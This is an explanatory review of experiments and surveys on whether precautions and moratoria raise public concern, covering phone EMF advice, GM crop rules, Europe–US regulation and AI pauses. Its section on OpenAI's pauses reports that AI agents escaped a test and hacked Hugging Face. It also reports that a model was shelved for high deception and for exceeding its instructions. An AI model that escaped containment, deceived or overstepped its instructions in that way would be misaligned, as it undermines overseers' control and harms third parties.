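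Half of the texts also said that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough, but this sentence made no measurable difference. Wiedemann and Schütz found this surprising, since uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions, and wondered whether the sentence had been too weak. People may also pay more attention to the actions of authorities than to scientists' doubts. If so, a moratorium could alarm people who had ignored the scientific debate behind it.

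The texts did not fully isolate the effect of precautions. Participants who read about the Swiss limits or the local demands also learned that other authorities were not satisfied with the commission's assurance. That disagreement may have worried people as much as the precautions did. Real moratoria often reveal similar disagreements, as when some European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine and others kept using it.

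The second experiment, in March 2004, involved 84 people at the same university. Some read only the basic text, and others also read that many local authorities, as a precaution, wanted residents to have a say in where companies put masts. This group had less trust that public health was protected (*p* = 0.021). They also felt slightly more threatened, but the difference was not significant.

The evidence for a loss of trust is weak because the sample was small and the researchers tested three outcomes. In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) tested the idea again with 639 people at two Swiss universities. According to Böhmert, precautions again increased concern but did not affect trust in health protection.

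### Larger samples and smaller effects

A much larger experiment produced less consistent results. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, compared several kinds of precaution and two ways of presenting them. They recruited 3,902 students in Australia, Brazil, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Precautions increased perceived risk in some countries and with some texts, but the effects were weaker and often not significant. The researchers found no evidence that precautions reduce concern.

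In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, Boehmert (also spelled Böhmert), Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) combined the experiments available by March 2017. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages, expressed in standard deviations.

Precautions increased the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). These effects are small. If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read about a precaution would rate the risk higher than one who had not about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if precautions had no effect.

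A small average effect can hide opposite reactions. Böhmert describes a 2004 British survey by Barnett and colleagues about a government leaflet on mobile phones. For each precaution in the leaflet, 40% to 50% of people said the advice made them more concerned, and 20% to 30% said it made them less concerned. Fewer than a third recognised the advice, so the leaflet probably had less influence on the public than these answers suggest.

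### Who reacts, and whether wording helps

Böhmert questioned 298 students at the University of Wollongong in Australia to try to identify which people react to precautions. Some read that certain experts strongly recommended that young children not use mobile phones at all. These students rated phones as 0.31 standard deviations more threatening, and their trust in health protection was 0.29 standard deviations lower. A similar text about keeping masts away from kindergartens, schools and hospitals did not significantly increase the perceived threat from masts.

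The warning about phones had its clearest effect on women who were not generally anxious. But Böhmert tested many combinations of personality traits and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this pattern could be due to chance.

Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, looked for a way to word precautionary advice without causing alarm. They divided 1,717 Australians, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender and region, into six groups. Some people read that authorities gave the advice to help those who wanted to reduce their exposure. Others read that the precautions worked because their own phone usually exposed them to more radio waves than distant masts did, and holding it further away reduced exposure sharply.

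Participants rated the danger of making a call on a scale from 1 to 7, first in general, then assuming they took no precautions, and finally assuming they took precautions.

| What people read | In general | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.07 | 4.30 | 3.08 |
| Limits protect health | 4.21 | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| The same, plus precautions | 4.35 | 4.55 | 3.11 |
| Precautions and the reason for them | 4.20 | 4.49 | 3.01 |
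| Precautions and how they work | 4.50 | 5.05 | 3.03 |
| Precautions and both explanations | 4.49 | 5.03 | 3.08 |

The precautions alone raised the general rating by 0.14 points, which was not significant. Explaining the reason for the advice made no significant difference either. Explaining how the precautions worked raised the rating for calls made without precautions by half a point, or 0.33 standard deviations, but did not lower the rating for calls made with them. People evidently accepted that the precautions were useful and concluded that going without them was more dangerous than they had thought.

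Böhmert then re-examined the 560 Australians from this group who had read the basic text with or without precautions. The difference between men and women did not reappear, but general anxiety still mattered. Women with low anxiety thought unprotected calls more dangerous if they had read the advice. People with high anxiety thought calls with precautions less dangerous if they had read it. The advice may slightly alarm calm people and reassure anxious ones.

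### Anxiety and symptoms

People can rate a phone as more dangerous without being afraid of it. Böhmert also measured the Wollongong students' anxiety after they had read the texts, and it was no higher among those who had read the warnings. Of the 145 students who read the warnings, 6 had unusually high anxiety for their age, compared with 7 of the 153 who read only the basic text.

Precautions could still affect how people feel near a device by triggering a nocebo response, a symptom that someone develops because they expect harm. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, seated 137 people in front of what looked like an experimental Wi-Fi antenna at a German university. All read official information about safety limits, and about half also read advice to keep exposure low, for instance by using cables.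 A green light then flashed for two minutes at a time, six times, while the participants wrongly believed the antenna was transmitting.

Sixty-one percent of participants thought they had sensed the field at least once. Those who had read the precautions reported slightly more symptoms, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.52). They also thought they had sensed the field in an average of 2.1 of the six trials, compared with 1.5 in the other group (*p* = 0.08). A large nocebo effect from reading the precautions is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not rule out a small one. Existing beliefs mattered more, as participants who already considered such fields dangerous reported a greater increase in symptoms.

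### The 2025 study on 5G

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, revived public concern and prompted researchers to test the effect again. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, questioned 727 Germans and 721 Greeks in spring 2024. All participants read that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some uncertainty remained, particularly about 5G. About half also read six ways to reduce exposure from their own phones, based on advice from the two countries' authorities.

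All the scores below run from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the average without the precautions and then the average with them.

| Measure | Germany | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about radio waves from phones and masts | 2.61 → 2.77 | 3.85 → 3.97 |
| Danger without precautions | 3.21 → 3.56 | 4.40 → 4.64 |
| Danger with precautions | 2.61 → 2.67 | 3.27 → 3.44 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.57 → 4.73 | 4.04 → 4.23 |
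| Belief in one's ability to take precautions | 4.54 → 5.25 | 4.61 → 4.88 |

In the main analysis, the only significant change in perceived risk was in Germany, where people rated phones as about 0.23 standard deviations more dangerous without precautions. The corresponding increase in Greece only just missed significance (*p* = 0.06), so the two countries may not have reacted differently. Trust did not fall in either country. In Greece it was slightly higher among people who had read the precautions, after the researchers adjusted for how much the subject mattered to each person.

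The researchers had expected the advice to have less effect on people interested in the subject, but they did not find this. In Germany, the advice increased worry more among people who often thought about phones and health.

Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues offer several reasons why they found less alarm than the Innsbruck experiments did. Their participants read about steps they could take themselves, whereas people in Innsbruck had mostly read about what officials and communities might do. The researchers also avoided the word "electrosmog". By 2024, people had lived with mobile phones for another twenty years and may have worried about them less.

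Together, the experiments suggest that precautions probably make phones and masts seem slightly more dangerous, at least for a short time. The effect is less reliable in samples of the general population than it first seemed in studies of students. There is no good evidence that precautions reduce perceived risk overall, as politicians had hoped, or that they cause widespread anxiety. Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the early finding about trust.

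### Vermont's labels and the sense of control

The best-known evidence that a protective measure can reassure people comes from Vermont's compulsory labels on genetically engineered food. Kolodinsky and Lusk analysed 7,871 survey answers from Vermont and the rest of the country, and reported that the labels reduced opposition by 19%. Their study has an advantage over the phone experiments in that it examined a real policy that people encountered while shopping. But people were not randomly assigned to live in Vermont, and the result depends heavily on which surveys one compares.

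The 19% figure also depends on how the researchers calculated it. Their preferred model, which assumes that an earlier rise in opposition would have continued, estimates the effect at 0.594 points on a five-point scale and predicts a score of 3.077 with the labels. The 19% is the effect divided by that score. The fall is 16% if the effect is instead divided by 3.671, the predicted score without the labels. The simple difference-in-differences estimate of 0.28 points implies a fall of only about 7%.

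The law had little time to work because a federal law replaced it within a month. Labels stayed on many packages for months, so Vermonters could still see them during the next survey, in November 2016. But the share who said they had sought or noticed information about genetic engineering did not change significantly. Kolodinsky and Lusk give this as evidence that a burst of publicity did not cause the fall in opposition. It also makes it uncertain how many people had noticed the labels.

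If the labels did reassure people, a plausible reason is that they gave people a sense of control. A shopper who sees "produced with genetic engineering" on a packet can buy something else. The required wording was also neutral, and seeing it on familiar products might have shown people that they had been eating such food for years without trouble. The Innsbruck texts about phones, by contrast, began with a debate about health risks. The surveys did not measure control or trust, so this explanation is untested.

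The phone experiments support it only in part. In the 5G study, advice made people more confident that they could protect themselves, without reducing their trust. But it also made unprotected calls seem more dangerous to Germans, and in the 2016 experiment, people who learned how well the precautions worked became more concerned about going without them. Having control may limit alarm without preventing it. No experiment has yet used otherwise identical texts to compare steps people can take themselves with measures a government imposes.

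### From advice to a moratorium

A moratorium is a much stronger measure than a label or a suggestion to use a headset. It also leaves individuals no choice, which makes it more like the stricter Swiss limits than the advice in the 5G study. These differences suggest that a moratorium should cause more alarm than the later experiments found. But it removes the source of the danger, which may calm people, as the closure of Germany's oldest reactors seems to have done. Headset advice leaves the phone in use, so experiments on it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

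The experiments also measured reactions to a short text, usually within minutes. Böhmert found only one study, by Cousin and Siegrist, that checked whether the effect persisted, and it found no lasting change in a fairly small sample. A moratorium that stays in the news for years might have a more durable effect, or people might get used to it.

There is some evidence that caution can spread to closely related equipment. In a 2010 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Böhmert also describes, people who read how to reduce exposure from their phones were less willing to accept a mast near their homes than people who read a few basic facts. The advice about phones apparently affected opinion of masts, although both belong to the same network and emit the same kind of waves. Researchers have also found that precautions about power lines increase the perceived risk of power lines. This extends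 the basic finding to a second technology but does not show that caution about one technology affects attitudes toward the other.

The first Innsbruck experiment nearly tested whether a precaution against one technology makes people warier of others. Wiedemann and Schütz asked participants how they felt about BSE, nuclear power, smoking, genetically engineered food, climate change and crime, but only before anyone had read about a precaution, to check that the groups were alike. Repeating the six questions afterwards would have shown any immediate effect.

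## Countries compared: does caution about one technology go with caution about others?

If halting one technology makes a society warier of others, countries that have halted one should be more cautious about technology in general. Researchers have compared how strict countries' rules are and what their people expect from new technologies. A correlation would not prove that the halts caused the caution, but if there is none, a strong effect is hard to believe.

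### A random sample of 100 risks

Many commentators describe Europe as cautious and the United States as willing to take risks, often citing genetically modified food. Such arguments usually rest on a few disputes that may be well known because the two sides differed so much. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this bias. They collected 403 published lists of risks, dropped the entries about other regions, merged duplicates, and drew 100 of the remaining 2,878 risks at random.

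For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Western Europe or the United States had stricter rules. They scored +1 for Western Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They worked separately, settled disagreements by discussion, and gave less weight to judgments they were unsure of. Early action has a large effect on the scores, because the first side to regulate a risk counts as stricter every year until the other catches up.

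Over the whole period, the weighted average was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (stricter American rules) to +1 (stricter European rules), so neither side was clearly more cautious. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five. Moving one risk from −1 to +1 adds 0.02 to an average of 100 risks, so three such moves would produce the whole change. It would take six to produce the change in the unweighted average.

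| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The first row includes 12 risks for which the researchers found no rules on either side. Even the small shift towards Europe may be overstated. The US-based team had trouble finding older European rules, which could make Europe look laxer in the 1970s than it was.

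These results count against the idea that Europe's caution about modified crops spread to the rest of its regulation. The shift began around 1990, eight years before the EU stopped approving the crops, and the trend went the other way for many risks. However, the scores end in 2004, the year approvals resumed, so they would not show any spread that took longer. Many of the 100 risks also had little to do with innovation. The sample included 17 workplace hazards, 13 transport hazards and 8 recreational hazards, and a government could become warier of new technology without changing its rules on any of them.

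### Vogel's case for a European shift

The political scientist David Vogel argues that the change was much larger. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary in The Regulatory Review of his book of the same title, he writes that American rules were usually the more cautious from 1960 to 1990, for instance on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. He says the EU has since been stricter on hormones in beef and milk, antibiotics in animal feed, modified crops, industrial chemicals, cosmetics and climate change.

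Two of the three causes Vogel gives are public pressure and politics. Alarms about unacceptable risks became louder and more frequent in Europe, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had. Republicans in Congress turned against new environmental regulation in the mid-1990s, whereas European conservatives often supported it, and EU leaders tied the growth of the single market to higher standards.

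The third cause is how officials judge evidence. American agencies increasingly had to justify new rules with formal risk assessments, which guard against regulating something harmless. After a series of failures that many people blamed on weak regulation, Europeans adopted the precautionary principle to avoid missing a real danger.

BSE was the best known of these failures. British cattle began developing this fatal brain disease in the 1980s, and ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably infected people. The human form, variant CJD, has since killed almost 180 people in Britain. The European Commission report on the 2010 Eurobarometer lists BSE and contaminated blood among the causes of a "crisis of confidence" in technology and regulation during the 1990s.

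If this explanation is right, Europeans became more cautious because their governments had done too little and acted too late, which is almost the opposite of learning caution from a moratorium. The explanation also suggests that an early halt might sometimes prevent wider distrust, if it stops a disaster that would have discredited the regulators.

Vogel also describes how strict rules can spread without any change in people's fears. California and other American states have copied EU rules, and many global companies apply European standards to everything they sell because that is simpler. In these cases a restriction spreads to new places but usually still applies to the same product or substance.

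### The dispute over method

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a rival book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two others, combines the random sample with about a dozen case studies. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) compares the two books. Where both cover the same risk, their findings nearly always match, including that Europe became stricter on genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change. But the rival book also covers risks on which the United States became stricter, including tobacco, fine particles in the air and terrorism.

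Wiener and colleagues disagree with Vogel only about BSE. They found that the United States took more precautions against it than Europe did, both in restricting British beef and in turning away blood donors who might carry the human form of the disease. Vogel left out blood donation because his book was about risks that businesses cause. If Wiener and colleagues are right, Europe took weaker precautions against BSE even though the disease supposedly made Europeans more cautious. This is less surprising given that Americans had not lived through the failure.

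Vogel defended the choice of cases by saying that the book was about important risks caused by business, and that a random sample gives a trivial risk as much weight as a serious one. Wiener and colleagues responded by re-sorting their sample. They found that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, and that only five of those 80 had shifted from stricter rules in the United States to stricter rules in Europe. They added that the United States appeared more cautious about tobacco and fine particles, which both cause a great deal of illness and death.

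Counting only complete reversals is unfair to Vogel, who claimed them for some risks but not all. Vogel's broader claim is that the EU became more likely to have the stricter rule. In the sample, 21 risks moved towards Europe and 14 moved the other way, which supports a modest shift. Vogel is also right that importance matters, particularly here, because public fear is more likely to influence the rules for conspicuous new technologies than for ladders or sports injuries. But nobody has weighted the sample by importance, so the size of the shift among prominent technologies remains uncertain.

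Wiener and colleagues also question one of the causes Vogel proposes. American presidents had required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since around 1980, a decade before the supposed change, and the EU adopted a similar requirement in 2001. The researchers attribute most differences to the particular crisis, institutions and interest groups involved in each risk.

Clahsen and colleagues distinguish between countries that regulate the same risk differently because their experts read the evidence differently and those that agree on the evidence but not on how much risk is acceptable. A country that was cautious in general would accept less risk than others even when it agreed with them on the evidence, so many of its rules should be stricter. The mixed pattern in the sample is easier to explain if countries disagree about particular risks. Both books also reject fixed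 national attitudes to risk, since the rules on both sides changed within a generation.

### The precautionary principle in EU law

If caution about one technology spread to others in European law, it most likely did so through the adoption of the precautionary principle, which, unlike a single ban, can apply to any technology. Wiener and colleagues date that adoption to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which applied the principle to environmental policy. West German environmental law had used the idea since the 1970s.

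The EU then extended the precautionary principle to health and food, partly because of BSE. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on exports of British beef, ruling that authorities could act on an uncertain danger to health without waiting for proof. The European Commission issued general guidelines on the principle in 2000, a 2001 directive applied it to genetically modified organisms, and a 2002 regulation made it part of EU food law.

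The moratorium on modified crops did not bring the principle into EU law, because the treaty that did so was six years older. The European Community's suspension of BST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, is a slightly better candidate because it came earlier, in 1990. The EU later made the ban permanent. But any connection is speculative, because the treaty clause was about the environment and the case for the permanent ban was mainly about the welfare of cows.

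The evidence is better for influence in the other direction. When European governments announced in June 1999 that they would hold up approvals of genetically modified crops, they appealed to the precautionary principle, which gave them a respectable reason for a halt they already wanted. The moratorium may then have helped put the principle into the 2001 directive, one of the laws that governments wanted before they would approve crops again. That strengthened caution within the same field.

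BSE probably contributed to both developments by damaging trust in food regulators and making politicians want a rule that would let them act earlier next time. Laws that result from the same crisis can look as if one led to another.

### Optimism about eight technologies

The 2010 Eurobarometer also measured attitudes to eight technologies: solar energy, wind energy, computers and information technology, brain and cognitive enhancement, biotechnology, space exploration, nanotechnology and nuclear energy. The survey team counted how many of the eight each person expected to improve our way of life and how many each person expected to make things worse. The table compares the national averages.

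| Country | Restrictions by 2010 | Expected to improve life | Expected to make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Nuclear ban, modified crop bans | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Switzerland | Nuclear moratorium until 2000, modified crop moratorium | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Portugal | Grew modified maize | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Romania | Grew modified maize, used nuclear power | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Germany | Nuclear phase-out, modified crop ban | 4.7 | 1.4 |
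| Italy | Nuclear exit, blocked crop approvals | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| EU average | – | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Greece | Blocked crop approvals, modified crop ban | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | Vote for a nuclear phase-out | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Denmark | No nuclear power, blocked crop approvals | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Austria and Switzerland had each restricted both nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and they were the two least optimistic of the 32 countries in the survey, which fits the idea that caution about one technology spreads to others. But Sweden and Denmark were more optimistic and less pessimistic than the EU average, even though Swedes had voted to give up nuclear power and Denmark had rejected it and helped to block modified crops.

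A low score is not always a sign of caution. People in Portugal and Romania expected few of the technologies to do good, but they did not expect unusually many to do harm. A "don't know" answer counts as neither optimistic nor pessimistic, and 40% of people across the EU had no answer about nanotechnology. Greeks, by contrast, had slightly above-average hopes and well above-average fears.

Part of any link is also built into the measure, because two of the eight technologies are nuclear energy and biotechnology. A country that gave up nuclear power because its people disliked it will score lower for that reason alone. Across the EU, 39% were optimistic about nuclear energy and 53% about biotechnology. The average number of technologies people were optimistic about is the sum of the shares for each one, so these two contribute 0.92 to the average of 4.9.

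Austria's average was about 1.1 below the EU's. Even if no Austrians had been optimistic about nuclear energy or biotechnology, that would explain only 0.92 of the 1.1, so Austrians must also have been less optimistic than the EU average about some of the other six technologies. Almost as many Austrians were optimistic about biotechnology as were pessimistic, so those six probably account for much of the gap.

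The overlap matters more for pessimism. Nuclear energy and biotechnology received over half of the pessimistic answers in the EU. In the six EU countries that had banned modified crops, people expected an average of 1.4 technologies to make things worse, compared with 1.0 in the six that grew them (the Czech Republic, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Spain). Dislike of biotechnology and nuclear energy could account for all of that difference. The gap in optimism was smaller, with an average of 4.7 technologies in the countries with bans and 4.9 in those growing the crops, and it almost disappears without Austria.

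The index could also miss some caution because its list of technologies includes wind and solar energy, which many opponents of nuclear power support as a replacement. These may have raised Denmark's score. An index without energy or biotechnology would be a fairer test. Answers to the same questions from before each country's restrictions would also make the test fairer, since they could show whether Austrians were already less hopeful.

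Other parts of the survey suggest that by 2010 Europeans had regained much of their trust in the people who developed and regulated biotechnology, but remained cautious about modified food. An index of trust in the biotechnology industry had risen by 62 points since 1999, while support for modified food had kept falling. Several countries had also placed long moratoria on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, but 58% of Europeans now approved of it, most of them only under strict oversight.

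### Backlash across borders

All these comparisons treat countries as separate cases, but news from one country can change opinion in another. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, tested this with gene editing. In July 2020 they gave 1,075 Americans a short description of the technology. Some then read an invented news story about a scandal in which scientists had altered babies' DNA to remove genes linked to cancer. The researchers chose at random whether the story was set in the United States, Britain or China.

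The American scandal lowered support for public research funding, support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments, and confidence in American scientists, each by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The Chinese scandal also lowered all three. The British scandal clearly lowered only support for funding, and its effect on support for access to treatments was weaker (*p* = 0.07). The differences between the domestic and foreign scandals were small enough to be due to chance.

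Caution had therefore spread from one country to another, and from editing babies to treating patients. The survey asked only about gene editing, so it cannot show whether caution also spread to other technologies. None of the scandals increased demand for stricter regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted it. The story described a scandal rather than a halt, so the survey also cannot show how Americans would react if China suspended gene editing.

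The invented story was based on the news, which broke on 26 November 2018, that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the genes of several embryos and that babies had been born from them. In an earlier version of the study, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2021) analysed about 50,000 English-language tweets about CRISPR from the weeks before and after the news. A score for positive wording fell from 0.61 to 0.50, and tweets became more negative in every country with enough of them to analyse. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because many of the later tweets were presumably about the scandal itself, and people can condemn one scientist without turning against the technology.

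The 2021 version also reports that some participants read that the World Health Organization was monitoring the research, and that this did not restore their confidence. A moratorium is much more visible than monitoring, but the result suggests that not all official oversight calms people.

A scandal can also frighten scientists and investors more than the public. In 1999 an 18-year-old American, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. Jennifer Doudna later said that his death made the field "go away, mostly, for at least a decade". Yet in 2010, 64% of Europeans approved of gene therapy.

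### Patents, trials and scientists

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt also offer some evidence on whether caution slows innovation. They combined three surveys of gene-editing law into a strictness score for 39 countries. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were among the strictest, and China, Ireland and the United States among the most permissive. The researchers then used published papers to track where more than 100,000 gene scientists worked, and checked whether strict rules became a greater disadvantage after CRISPR arrived in 2012.

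O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate a small effect on jobs, with a strict country such as Germany losing about 31 gene-editing researchers to more permissive countries between 2012 and 2019. The gap in patents was larger. Each extra point of strictness, on a scale about five points long, went with about 180 fewer gene-editing patent applications a year after 2012, on top of any earlier shortfall. Strict countries also fell further behind in clinical trials, though that result was only marginally significant.

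The researchers allowed for differences in wealth, research spending and universities, but China and the United States might still have pulled ahead in gene editing after 2012 whatever their rules were. The researchers also checked scientists in an unrelated field and found no similar change in where they moved. The disadvantage therefore seems to have been specific to gene editing, which is some evidence that strict rules in one field did not make the countries that had them less attractive to scientists in general.

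These are effects of laws, and a country's laws can differ widely from its people's attitudes. Sweden had some of the strictest gene-editing rules, but Swedes were among the most optimistic Europeans about biotechnology. Switzerland was the second least optimistic country about the eight technologies, yet it regularly files more European patent applications per person than any other country. Its large drug companies and wealthy universities evidently affect patenting more than public optimism does. A study that linked public attitudes directly to patents, investment or growth would have to control for such advantages and allow for the possibility that successful industries make people more optimistic.

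### What comparing countries can detect

Comparing countries this way is better for ruling out large effects than for finding small ones. If giving up nuclear power or modified crops reliably made people distrust technology, we would not expect people in Denmark and Sweden to have been so hopeful about it. But only a few countries have restricted either, and they differ in so many other ways that including one unusual country, such as Austria, can create or remove an apparent pattern.

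Comparing countries will also underestimate a halt's effect if the halt makes people in the other countries more cautious too, as may have happened with the vaccine pauses. Regular surveys within each country, begun before a halt and covering technologies it did not affect, would be much stronger evidence than a difference between Austria and Denmark in a single year.

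## AI pauses tried and proposed, and how the public has responded

No government has halted AI development in general, and the halts so far have been narrow. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, and its maker, OpenAI, later interrupted some of its own work and cancelled a product. Worldwide halts to the most advanced development have only been proposed. Pollsters already ask about AI regularly, so if a general pause ever comes, researchers will have the earlier surveys that they lacked for recombinant DNA and fracking.

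### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched the previous November. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the chatbot. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that the authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. During the block, Italians could still use rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard, and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

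Since the objection was about privacy, the suspension gave people little reason to think that AI was dangerous in other ways. Researchers have mostly used the suspension to measure what people lose when they can't use a chatbot. Two teams studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every action.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the suspension and four after it began. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. The researchers suggest that beginners had been losing time to the chatbot's mistakes. An earlier version of the study,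 *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. It found instead that the Italians' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the suspension to four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, mainly among novices, and reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But over a longer period, other things, such as public holidays, have more time to affect the countries differently.

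Neither team asked programmers what they thought of AI, but the programmers' behaviour gives little sign of fear. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians used virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, to get around the block. The increase in shared work after access returned also suggests that programmers were not avoiding the chatbot. But programmers are not typical of the public, and people who had never used ChatGPT may have drawn a different lesson from the block.

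The suspension also affected investors. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for Italian shares widened, particularly for companies that few analysts followed. Small investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to understand these companies. The wider gap reflects the loss of a useful tool and does not show that investors had become more cautious about technology.

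### OpenAI's own pauses

In 2026 AI agents created by OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week later. The company then paused the training of new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its testing environments more securely.

OpenAI restricted its work again that August, after tests of its next model, Astra. It said it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down. OpenAI released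 the model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had otherwise looked like a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

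Only the two-week halt to training closely resembles a moratorium. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it withheld one product but continued to develop others, much as a drug company might abandon a medicine that fails a trial. Each decision also came with alarming news about hacking or deception. If people became more worried afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the decision or the news had worried them, as it was with the vaccine pauses.

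### Proposals for a wider halt

Campaigners have proposed much broader halts, most of them aimed at preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months | A deadline |
| Public statement, late 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set period | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
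| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above a computing limit, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A way to develop superintelligence safely |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity, published the open letter on 22 March 2023. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months, but the leading companies kept training larger models. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories and received contributions from 37. Almost none had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause. They mainly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". If the letter had the effect they wanted, a call for a pause can spread concern even if no pause follows.

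The 2025 statement makes lifting the prohibition depend partly on public opinion. If the prohibition made people more afraid of AI, it would therefore be harder to lift, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

The draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed of these proposals. The institute is a research group that wants to prevent superintelligence until there is a safe way to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model at 10<sup>24</sup>, and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the treaty would forbid companies to train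 even some models that already exist, though people could keep using current AI.

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. It would restrict some research on algorithms and might widen those restrictions later. Scientists also use such chips for other computing, so the treaty would probably bring some work outside AI under supervision from the start. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement, but accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

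In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. In November, Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

People inside the industry have mostly asked for milder measures. In July 2026 senior employees of the largest AI companies urged the American government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories also endorsed a slower pace on 12 September.

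ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) describes what some company heads meant by a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as employees, and governments to coordinate the slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman said "pacing" meant that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman's version is not a moratorium because it does not require anyone to suspend a particular activity.

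### Concern without a general pause

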